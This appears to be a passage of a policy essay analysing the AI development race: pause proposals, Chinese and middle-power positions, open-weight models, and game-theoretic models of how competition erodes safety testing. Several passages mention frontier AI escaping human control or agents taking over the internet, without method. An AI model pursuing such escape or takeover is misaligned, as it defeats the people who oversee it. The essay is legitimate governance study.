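In June 2026, Anthropic made a case for inclusion. Its report *When AI Builds Itself* asked for the option to slow or pause frontier development, provided that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. A company that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a critical Chinese analysis, infers that the pause would need both America and China. It objects that no agreement could cover all the thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups that also work on AI. But few of them could afford to train a frontier model, so the objection rules out a complete pause but not a useful one.

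There is also a theoretical argument that each superpower would gain from including the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the beliefs that superintelligence (AI more capable than people in every field) would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. These beliefs make a race to superintelligence look attractive, but the paper argues that if both are true, the race is extremely dangerous because it raises the risk that great powers go to war, that developers lose control of their systems, and that the winner's power undermines liberal democracy.

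Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Some made-up payoffs for one country show how this works:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
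| Country races | 3 | 1 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability $p$, then holding back is worth $4p$ on average and racing is worth $3p + (1-p)$. Holding back is better once $p$ exceeds one half. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at every value of $p$, so more trust would not help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

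Under the same payoffs, China's willingness to join an agreement depends on its terms. Suppose a deal keeps China permanently in second place, which reduces the value of mutual restraint to China from 4 to 3.25. China would then have to be at least 80% sure of American compliance to join. If the value fell to 3 or less, even complete certainty wouldn't be enough. The main objection to a plan that slows AI development worldwide while preserving an American lead is that it may remove China's reason to agree.

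### What China says it wants

Chinese commentators judged Amodei's September essay in similar terms. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that Chinese experts believe Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate share the goal of containing China and keeping America's technological dominance. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the essay fearmongering. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, argues that crowning a winner would clearly not make the shared risks disappear.

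Bauschard makes a related criticism from the American side. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but he assumes that the Chinese state will keep control of the same systems. If loss of control is the main danger, an accident in China could hurt Americans as much as one in the United States. Keeping China a year behind would then delay a Chinese accident by a year, and would prevent it only if someone used that year to find a way to control such systems and shared it.

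The most authoritative Chinese statement appeared in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that no country can manage such risks alone. The China specialist Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

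Qing Yuan blames the lack of cooperation on unnamed countries that repeatedly impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. The essay argues that these policies have eroded the trust great powers need to control military AI or assess risks together, and have widened the already large AI gap between countries. It cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of venture investment in the field.

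The essay calls for safety red lines, early-warning and emergency systems, and human control of AI, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Under its proposal, each state would choose its own form of regulation and leave industry room to experiment. Countries would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust before tackling harder ones. Qing Yuan also complains that global standards take years to negotiate. An approach that starts with disaster relief could easily take longer than the six to twelve months in which Amodei expects AI agents to become capable of taking over the internet.

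钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026) made a similar argument in an earlier *Qiushi* commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in July. The commentary treats loss of control as a real risk and the incident as proof that America pays too little attention to safety. It calls on leading companies to proceed cautiously and add guardrails, but says that refusing to develop AI is never the answer.

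It's unclear from these texts whether China objects to slowing down or only to slowing down on American terms. Some statements suggest that better terms wouldn't be enough. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that regulation should make systems trustworthy without holding back progress. Chinese companies also talk openly about recursive self-improvement. jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

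However, export controls haven't stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs reports, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's brief account of the talks adds little. The talks weaken the claim that a policy of preserving the lead over China rules out all cooperation. But such guardrails require little of either side, whereas a limit on frontier development would require China to give up trying to catch up. Advocates of inclusion may well have to offer China access to chips in return, which would shorten the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

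### Why middle powers might act first

Some people hope that other countries can break this deadlock. They argue that states with no chance of winning the race have the most reason to stop it, because they face the same danger from superintelligence as the superpowers but have no prospect of owning it. A middle power that does nothing to stop the race has to ally itself with one superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. Supporters of a coalition call this the "vassal's wager".

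Having a national AI company doesn't necessarily change a country's position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts France and Canada among the states without a frontier developer, even though Mistral and Cohere train their own general-purpose models. It uses the threshold of $10^{26}$ computing operations in California's Senate Bill 53, and both companies' estimated compute is below that.

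*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes an emerging alliance of national leaders that includes Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway, Mark Carney of Canada, Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland. In September, Støre and Stubb published a two-page paper suggesting a global supervisory regime to keep AI under human control. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, and Macron's government asked the UN Security Council to focus on AI and security. The leaders and their aides said they were acting because Washington seemed reluctant to.

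Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, argues more narrowly that Canada and the European Union should jointly demand visibility into the most capable models. These models are often unreleased, so governments outside America can't examine them. The US government has also pressed its partners to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and an executive order of 29 September gives the two terms the same meaning. Bello worries that if every AI system already counts as a superintelligence, the word can no longer mark a threshold at which stricter checks begin.

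The most drastic proposal is a treaty among middle powers to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. It would work in stages:

1. The treaty takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.
2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
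3. If a country pursues dangerous research without accepting verification, members impose penalties that rise from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
4. Each new member makes it more costly to stay outside. Eventually one superpower could do serious harm to the other by joining, so both have a reason to join early.

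The population condition is hard to meet. The European Union, Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan and South Korea together produce well over a fifth of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's population. They would need India or several other very populous countries to join them, and many such countries care more about gaining access to AI than about stopping it.

These countries control things the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Europe is a large market for American AI services. A related proposal would also forbid citizens of member states from assisting banned projects, which would deny those projects talent as well as equipment. In return, members could use supervised compute and safe applications.

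But America could press coalition members one at a time, and the first to give in might get the best terms. Supporters suggest heavy penalties for leaving the coalition. They concede that the plan requires governments to believe deeply in the danger, and that it depends on timing. A superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept a year or two of sanctions in exchange for a permanent advantage.

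Forethought proposes using almost the same assets for the opposite purpose. In its scenario, American companies probably build superintelligence, and the United States could end up producing 99% of the world's output. Forethought therefore argues that middle powers should help America beat China and use America's need for their help as leverage. ASML would supply the American side generously under this plan, whereas under the treaty it would withhold machines from both sides until they accepted verification. A middle power can't follow both strategies, and its choice depends on whether it fears being left behind more than it fears the technology.

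### What middle powers have done so far

These countries' existing laws are much weaker than the proposals. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, up to 30 July 2026. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these four areas. But only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law, and outside the European Union no jurisdiction legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Most jurisdictions have set up bodies that can observe frontier models but have no power to act on what they find.

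Anton Leicht, whose critique the same study discusses, thinks middle powers shouldn't expect to do much more. He points to repeated delays in implementing the EU's AI Act and to the US government, which treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. He recommends that middle powers govern how people deploy AI and stop trying to constrain the companies that build it.

The dispute is partly about whether companies can make a separate version for each market. European privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems, and maintaining a second, weaker system elsewhere then made no sense. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full safety documentation. But some scholars argue that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires changes to the model itself, which are expensive to undo for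 other markets. The EU can therefore use access to its market to spread safety measures built into the model, but has little power to spread disclosure this way. Neither argument shows that market access could limit how a company uses an unreleased model in California.

Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, adds that private companies, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. Schwab and colleagues cite researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, who think meaningful global coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, because companies hold the data on what models can do and international institutions can't enforce commitments.

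There is more agreement on less ambitious goals. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, draws on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and finds that very different forums are arriving at similar priorities, including accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers. Turbov considers this convergence more durable than a negotiated bargain because each body reached it independently. Middle powers could build on these shared priorities, but Turbov's list doesn't include the speed of frontier development.

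### The case for more developers

Other people think the greater danger is that too few organisations will control AI. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, made this case in a blog post on 13 September, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu expects society to move towards one of two extremes. In one, AI greatly raises everyone's standard of living. In the other, a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI, which he compares to the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent the second outcome, and wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone.

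An event in June 2026 shows why people outside America might agree. According to Fudan University, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all foreigners' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. A foreign hospital or bank that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model three days after its release, because of a decision in which its own government had no say. Turbov describes the same concern among South-East Asian governments, that relying entirely on one power's AI for critical infrastructure would give that power leverage over their strategic choices.

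Open-weight models offer some protection, because nobody can recall a copy that a customer already has. 周 (Zhou, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, emphasises that organisations can run Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on their own servers without a licence fee. Zhou says using these models costs a fraction, or even less than a tenth, of what comparable closed American models cost. Zhou presents this as a challenge to companies that profit from keeping models closed, and says Europe is using Chinese models to reduce its dependence on American suppliers.

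That independence is limited, because a customer who downloads Kimi K3 keeps it but still depends on Moonshot to publish the next model. Zhou also reports that Europe gets 60% of its AI chips from Nvidia, so a European company that replaced an American model with a Chinese one would probably still run it on American hardware.

Advocates also argue that openness improves safety. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them for defensive work. Outsiders can run experiments on published weights that would require the developer's permission on a closed model. But they usually can't see the training data, and attackers can modify the same weights.

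Not all governments that want national AI capacity want a national champion at the frontier, and Brookings doubts they could afford one. American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, and five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. National projects worth a few billion dollars each are unlikely to change that balance. Brookings recommends that middle powers pool their efforts and concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and legal control matter more than cost.

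Canada has chosen a similar approach. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, David Lametti, Canada's UN ambassador, explains why the country gave up on comprehensive AI legislation in favour of "sovereign capacity", targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues.

Trailing developers can disperse less power the further they lag behind the frontier. A model a year behind may be good enough to keep a tax office running during a dispute with Washington. It would be much less useful against a company or government whose newest models could find weaknesses in that office's computers. To check that kind of power, trailing developers need to be close behind the leaders, which is also when they put the most commercial pressure on them.

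### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Many advocates of dispersal suspect that the leading companies talk about danger to keep others out. Sacks has accused Anthropic of comparing AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to advance its own AI. He thinks the company wants rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic's June proposal was meant to freeze the competition. Even Altman, who runs another leading company, has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

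The timing added to the suspicion. As Fudan University points out, Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. It published its report on pausing on 4 June and released Fable 5 on 9 June. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) warns that the leaders' public positions also have large competitive, financial and political implications, without dismissing their sincerity.

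The incumbents have several answers. OpenAI argued in June that elected governments, not any single company or interest group, should decide the pace and rules of AI development. In September, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety talk is only a way to impress investors. Anthropic can point out that the rules Amodei proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that it has already delayed its next model.

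Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on which developers it slows. If every developer has to stop at its current level, the leaders keep their advantage, but if only the companies at the frontier have to stop, the others can catch up. Amodei's waiting period for new frontier models binds the leaders and would tend to shrink their lead, so the charge of protecting incumbents doesn't fit it well. His proposals on chips and distillation restrict developers behind the frontier. These proposals protect the leaders' market position whatever his motives are, so the case for them has to rest on national security.

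Critics of safety rules have interests too. Huang, who opposed Amodei's September essay, runs a company that sells chips to AI developers and would gain if there were more developers. Moonshot and Z.ai benefit when governments treat open weights as a safeguard against American power.

### Where the two views collide

People who want a broad agreement and people who want more developers often both object to a few American companies and one government making decisions for everyone else. Qing Yuan asks for joint control of AI and wider access to it in the same essay. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wants Canada and the European Union to put both technological sovereignty and global governance into a new charter. Carney proposed the technology stability body in September and was in Montreal on 29 October to make an announcement about Canada's digital sovereignty.

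The two aims are compatible as long as new capacity is for running models and adapting them to local needs. Canada could host its own hospital software and still support a limit on frontier training. The aims conflict when a country wants a developer that can advance the frontier, because governments negotiating a slowdown then have one more company to persuade and verify. If each company that could break an agreement has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply for the year is 86% with three such companies and 36% with 20.

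Supporters of dispersal would object that this calculation counts only one kind of risk. Three companies under one government may be easier to monitor, but that government can cut off everyone else's access to their models, as it did in June, or use the models for its own purposes with no comparable rival to restrain it. People who worry much more about losing control of AI than about people abusing it will want few developers at the frontier, while those with the opposite priority will want many and will think a strict agreement adds to the risk of abuse.

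Liu writes in his post that he wants frontier AI to be open to everyone, which requires companies like DeepSeek to keep up with Anthropic. But he also thinks AI will soon match him at his own specialty, writing the low-level programs that run models on chips, and he would rather not speed that up. He continues because he thinks that if he slowed down alone, other companies would still build the models and end his career in the same way.

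## Does pressure from behind make leading developers less careful?

Anthropic argues for a longer American lead partly on the grounds that companies test less and release sooner when rivals are close. If that is true, a trailing developer can make AI more dangerous without building anything dangerous itself. In most economists' models of this effect, competition can reduce caution, but the models differ on which competitors matter.

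### The gap to the runner-up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that much of the later work cites. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

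A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ measures hostility between the teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is $\Delta$ ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below $s-\Delta$, which gives it a payoff of just under $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $s(1-e)$. Undercutting therefore pays when

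$$s-\Delta > s(1-e), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is the gap and $e$ is the level of hostility, or full safety once $\Delta$ reaches $e$. With hostility of 0.5, a gap of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the gap cuts that chance to 20%.

A gap of 1 is the head start a team would gain by dropping every precaution, so the length of the lead matters relative to the time that precautions take. Suppose full precautions take six months and $e$ is 1. If the runner-up is two months behind, the leader takes only a third of the precautions. If the runner-up is six months behind, the leader takes all of them. By the same reasoning, a leader could delay for six weeks, as Anthropic did, without falling behind any rival that was at least six weeks behind it.

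For a given gap between the leader and the runner-up, teams further back don't affect the risk, because they would have to cut even more corners to win. Adding teams raises the risk only by making it more likely that one is close to the leader. With $e$ and $\mu$ both at 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

In late 2026, the closest rival of each leading developer is probably another leading developer. If so, Moonshot and Meta put no pressure on Anthropic in this model, however many months behind they are. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to slow down together, their closest rival would be the best developer outside the group, so trailing developers would limit how cautious the leaders could be.

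The number of teams matters more directly when teams don't know one another's capabilities. If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of $\mu/(en)$, where $n$ is the number of teams, or full safety (1) if the formula gives more than 1. Once there are enough teams that they choose less than full safety, each extra team makes all of them less careful. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk. With $e$ at 0.5 and $\mu$ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

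### When a leader can afford to wait

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses only once, whereas real companies watch each other and can change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

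In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once both firms are level with the threshold, they advance together at speed $g$. But if safety research is too far behind when the game begins, waiting for it isn't worthwhile, and the leader races forever.

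Whether pacing is worthwhile depends on profits and risk. A unit of progress raises a firm's own profits at rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate $\beta$, so when both advance together, both firms' profits grow at rate $\alpha-\beta$ per unit. Take two firms that start level with each other and with safety, and let $r$ be the rate at which they discount future profits. If they pace forever, they face no risk, and each dollar of current profit is worth

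$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

If they race forever, profits grow faster but a disaster may end them. With a constant disaster rate $\lambda$, the value is

$$R=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

Pacing is at least as good as racing when the denominator of $P$ is no larger than that of $R$, which simplifies to

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

In the full model, the risk can grow as capabilities get further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an *effective hazard*, the constant rate of risk that would make racing worth as much as it is under the changing risk.

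Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed, so $g=0.5$, and $\alpha-\beta=0.2$. The threshold is then $0.5\times0.2=0.1$. If time is measured in years, profits grow at 20% a year under racing and 10% under pacing. The firms do better by pacing if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 0.1 a year, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster in the first year.

Passing that threshold makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two firms that slow down together each give up growth at rate $\alpha-\beta$, but a firm that slows down alone gives up growth at the full rate $\alpha$, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the example, that cutoff is 0.25. When the effective hazard is between 0.1 and 0.25, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects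 of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in this middle range, in which a leader slows down until its rival catches up. The leader does better than by racing from the start if the rival then slows down too, but earns about 1.5% less if the rival keeps racing. The rival behaves the same way in both cases until it catches up, so the leader's decision depends entirely on what it expects the rival to do afterwards.

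In this model, the follower races to catch up in both the safe and the dangerous outcome, so its speed doesn't by itself make the leader careless. This result depends on the assumption that only the frontier creates risk, which means an open-weight system with poor safeguards adds no danger as long as it is behind the best closed one. The model also has only two firms, so it can't show how a third would affect an understanding between the leaders.

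Fudenberg and Koh find that high risk encourages restraint, whereas *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect. Its argument is that the loss enters every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. This is plausible when a rival is about to deploy something equally dangerous, because one company's waiting would then protect nobody. It is less plausible for a company clearly ahead of the rest, because the frontier stops advancing when that company stops.

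The models also differ on secrecy. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, teams usually become less careful when they know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that keeps its internal AI models hidden for a time $L$ can race undetected and build a lead of $L(1-g)$. With $g$ at 0.5, four months of secrecy give it a lead equal to two months of full-speed progress. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. Outside evaluators inside AI companies would shorten the period of secrecy, which supports the first step of Amodei's plan.

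### More rivals, or closer ones

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) concludes that having fewer, better-funded companies would be safer. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

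The case for chip controls depends partly on whether they drive trailing developers out of the race. If they do, there are fewer competitors and the risk falls. If they leave a trailing developer in the race with less compute, the effect is less clear. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few companies, giving them more resources can make the race safer, because they can put them into safety as well as speed.

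Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that two competitors are usually the worst case, although one alone would be safer than any group. The paper assumes that a catastrophe depends only on the least restrained player. A small cut in restraint improves a player's chance of winning in proportion to $(N-1)/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of players. This factor is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, so each player gains less from recklessness as the number grows beyond two.

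In this model, all players end up with the same level of restraint, and the most reckless player determines how low it can be. Polborn assumes that every player can match any other's strength simply by loosening restrictions, which a real developer that lacks chips can't do. The result therefore fits the three leaders better than it fits the companies behind them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the problem with a model of the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, identical companies choose what share of their compute to devote to making models more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys every company's business.

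| Companies and rule | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the assumptions of 18 months and 75% from the AI Futures Project, so the table shows how much competition could matter if they are right. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

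In the 75% case, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces risk by 33 times as much as it would need to under a common rule. Most of that difference comes from the prize, but restraint by one company also achieves much less than restraint by all. If one of the three drops to the research share that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would bring.

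Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the incentive to hurry. In Gan's model, when every company's share of compute for safety rises from 5% to 25%, racing companies also raise their share for capabilities, from 50% to 75%. Risk still falls, to 54%, but adding a common rule on speed to the same safety work would lower it to 4%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for audits from its signatories but sets no limit on speed.

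Gan leaves out foreign rivals and gives every company the same compute, so the table doesn't show what an extra company four months behind would do, but the model's formula for awarding the prize gives a rough idea. Each month of delay lowers a company's odds by about 7%, so a company that arrives four months late has 74% of the leader's odds, and one that arrives eight months late has 55%. On those numbers, Chinese developers would be serious competitors to the leaders. But Gan set the size of this effect so that companies in the model would race at the assumed speed, and didn't measure it in any market.

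In research on patent races, distant followers have much less influence. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a follower drops out when it has no chance of taking the lead. It stays in if it might leapfrog the leader, for example through an unexpected discovery or because the leader sees its progress only after a delay. Firms that are nearly level compete hard, but the others give up once one gets far enough ahead. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) and *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes.

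Laboratory experiments only partly support these predictions. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* found that tied players invested the most, leaders less, and followers the least. *Racing with uncertainty*, a test of Harris and Vickers's theory, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and that the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap grew.

AI developers have kept competing even when several months behind, contrary to the patent models' prediction that they would give up. This is probably because AI has no patent that gives the whole market to whoever arrives first. A company that is behind can still sell a cheaper model, or one that customers can run themselves. That keeps it in business, but it competes mainly for customers who don't need the best model, and a leader can respond by cutting prices without testing less.

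A rival can also give a company a reason to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two companies whose systems are likely to share the same faults. When one releases its system, the other learns whether its own is safe. If the advantage of going first is large, both may release too early. If the danger is greater, each may prefer to let the other take the risk, and if it is greater still, neither releases.

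### What people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in this position. They paired participants online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money.

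Players who chose Unsafe put their own winnings at risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game, and the chance was proportionally smaller for winners who had chosen it less often. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

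The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. When a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next. That effect was barely significant in one of the two full statistical models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

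Every participant had a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether having a close rival makes people less careful than having a distant one or none. The harm also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would harm others too. The result about rivals' moves still suggests that a leader's caution may depend less on how close its rivals are than on how carefully they behave.

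### After DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese releases offer a test of how leading companies respond when a trailing developer surprises them. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1, the model it most resembled. A week later, Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". On 31 January, OpenAI launched o3-mini, priced 63% below o1-mini, and gave free users access to a reasoning model for the first time.

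Although OpenAI released o3-mini soon after DeepSeek released R1, R1 probably didn't affect o3-mini's release date or testing. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman announced that outside safety researchers had tested o3-mini and that OpenAI would release it in about two weeks. OpenAI released it exactly two weeks later. R1 may well have influenced the price and the decision to include free users.

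The evidence on safeguards is mixed. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February, but didn't publish the system card describing its safety tests until 25 February. The timing doesn't show that DeepSeek caused the delay. But both leading companies later strengthened some protections. Anthropic introduced stricter security and misuse safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI added stronger safeguards against biological misuse to ChatGPT agent in July. The companies took these steps because of what the new models could do, and competition from China didn't prevent them.

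R1 had a clearer effect on what companies asked of government. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for federal rules that would override state AI laws. Anthropic used R1 to argue for tighter export controls. So a trailing developer can weaken outside checks on the leaders even if the leaders' own tests don't change.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came much closer to the frontier in July 2026. If scaling01 is right that OpenAI and Anthropic already had stronger models ready, they could have released them within days. But Anthropic took about seven weeks to release Claude Fable 5.1, and by the end of November it had paused general releases.

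Kimi K3 probably also put less pressure on prices than R1 did, since it wasn't always cheaper to run than American models. Still, the seven-week wait doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored Kimi K3, because the company might otherwise have waited longer. And Amodei's condition for a slowdown shows that Chinese competition affects how much he is willing to slow down.

### Rivals alongside and rivals behind

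The best-known reports of hurried testing concern competition among the leaders. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and *The Washington Post* later reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests into one week. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals. Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, which reports safety results, about three weeks later.

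This fits Armstrong's result that the runner-up matters most. OpenAI had more to fear from Google, which had similar models and far more users, than from a Chinese company some months behind. A longer lead over China would therefore leave most of the pressure in place. The evidence is biased, however, because American reporters have sources inside OpenAI who can describe a rushed launch, and those sources may name the competitors they think about most.

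### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

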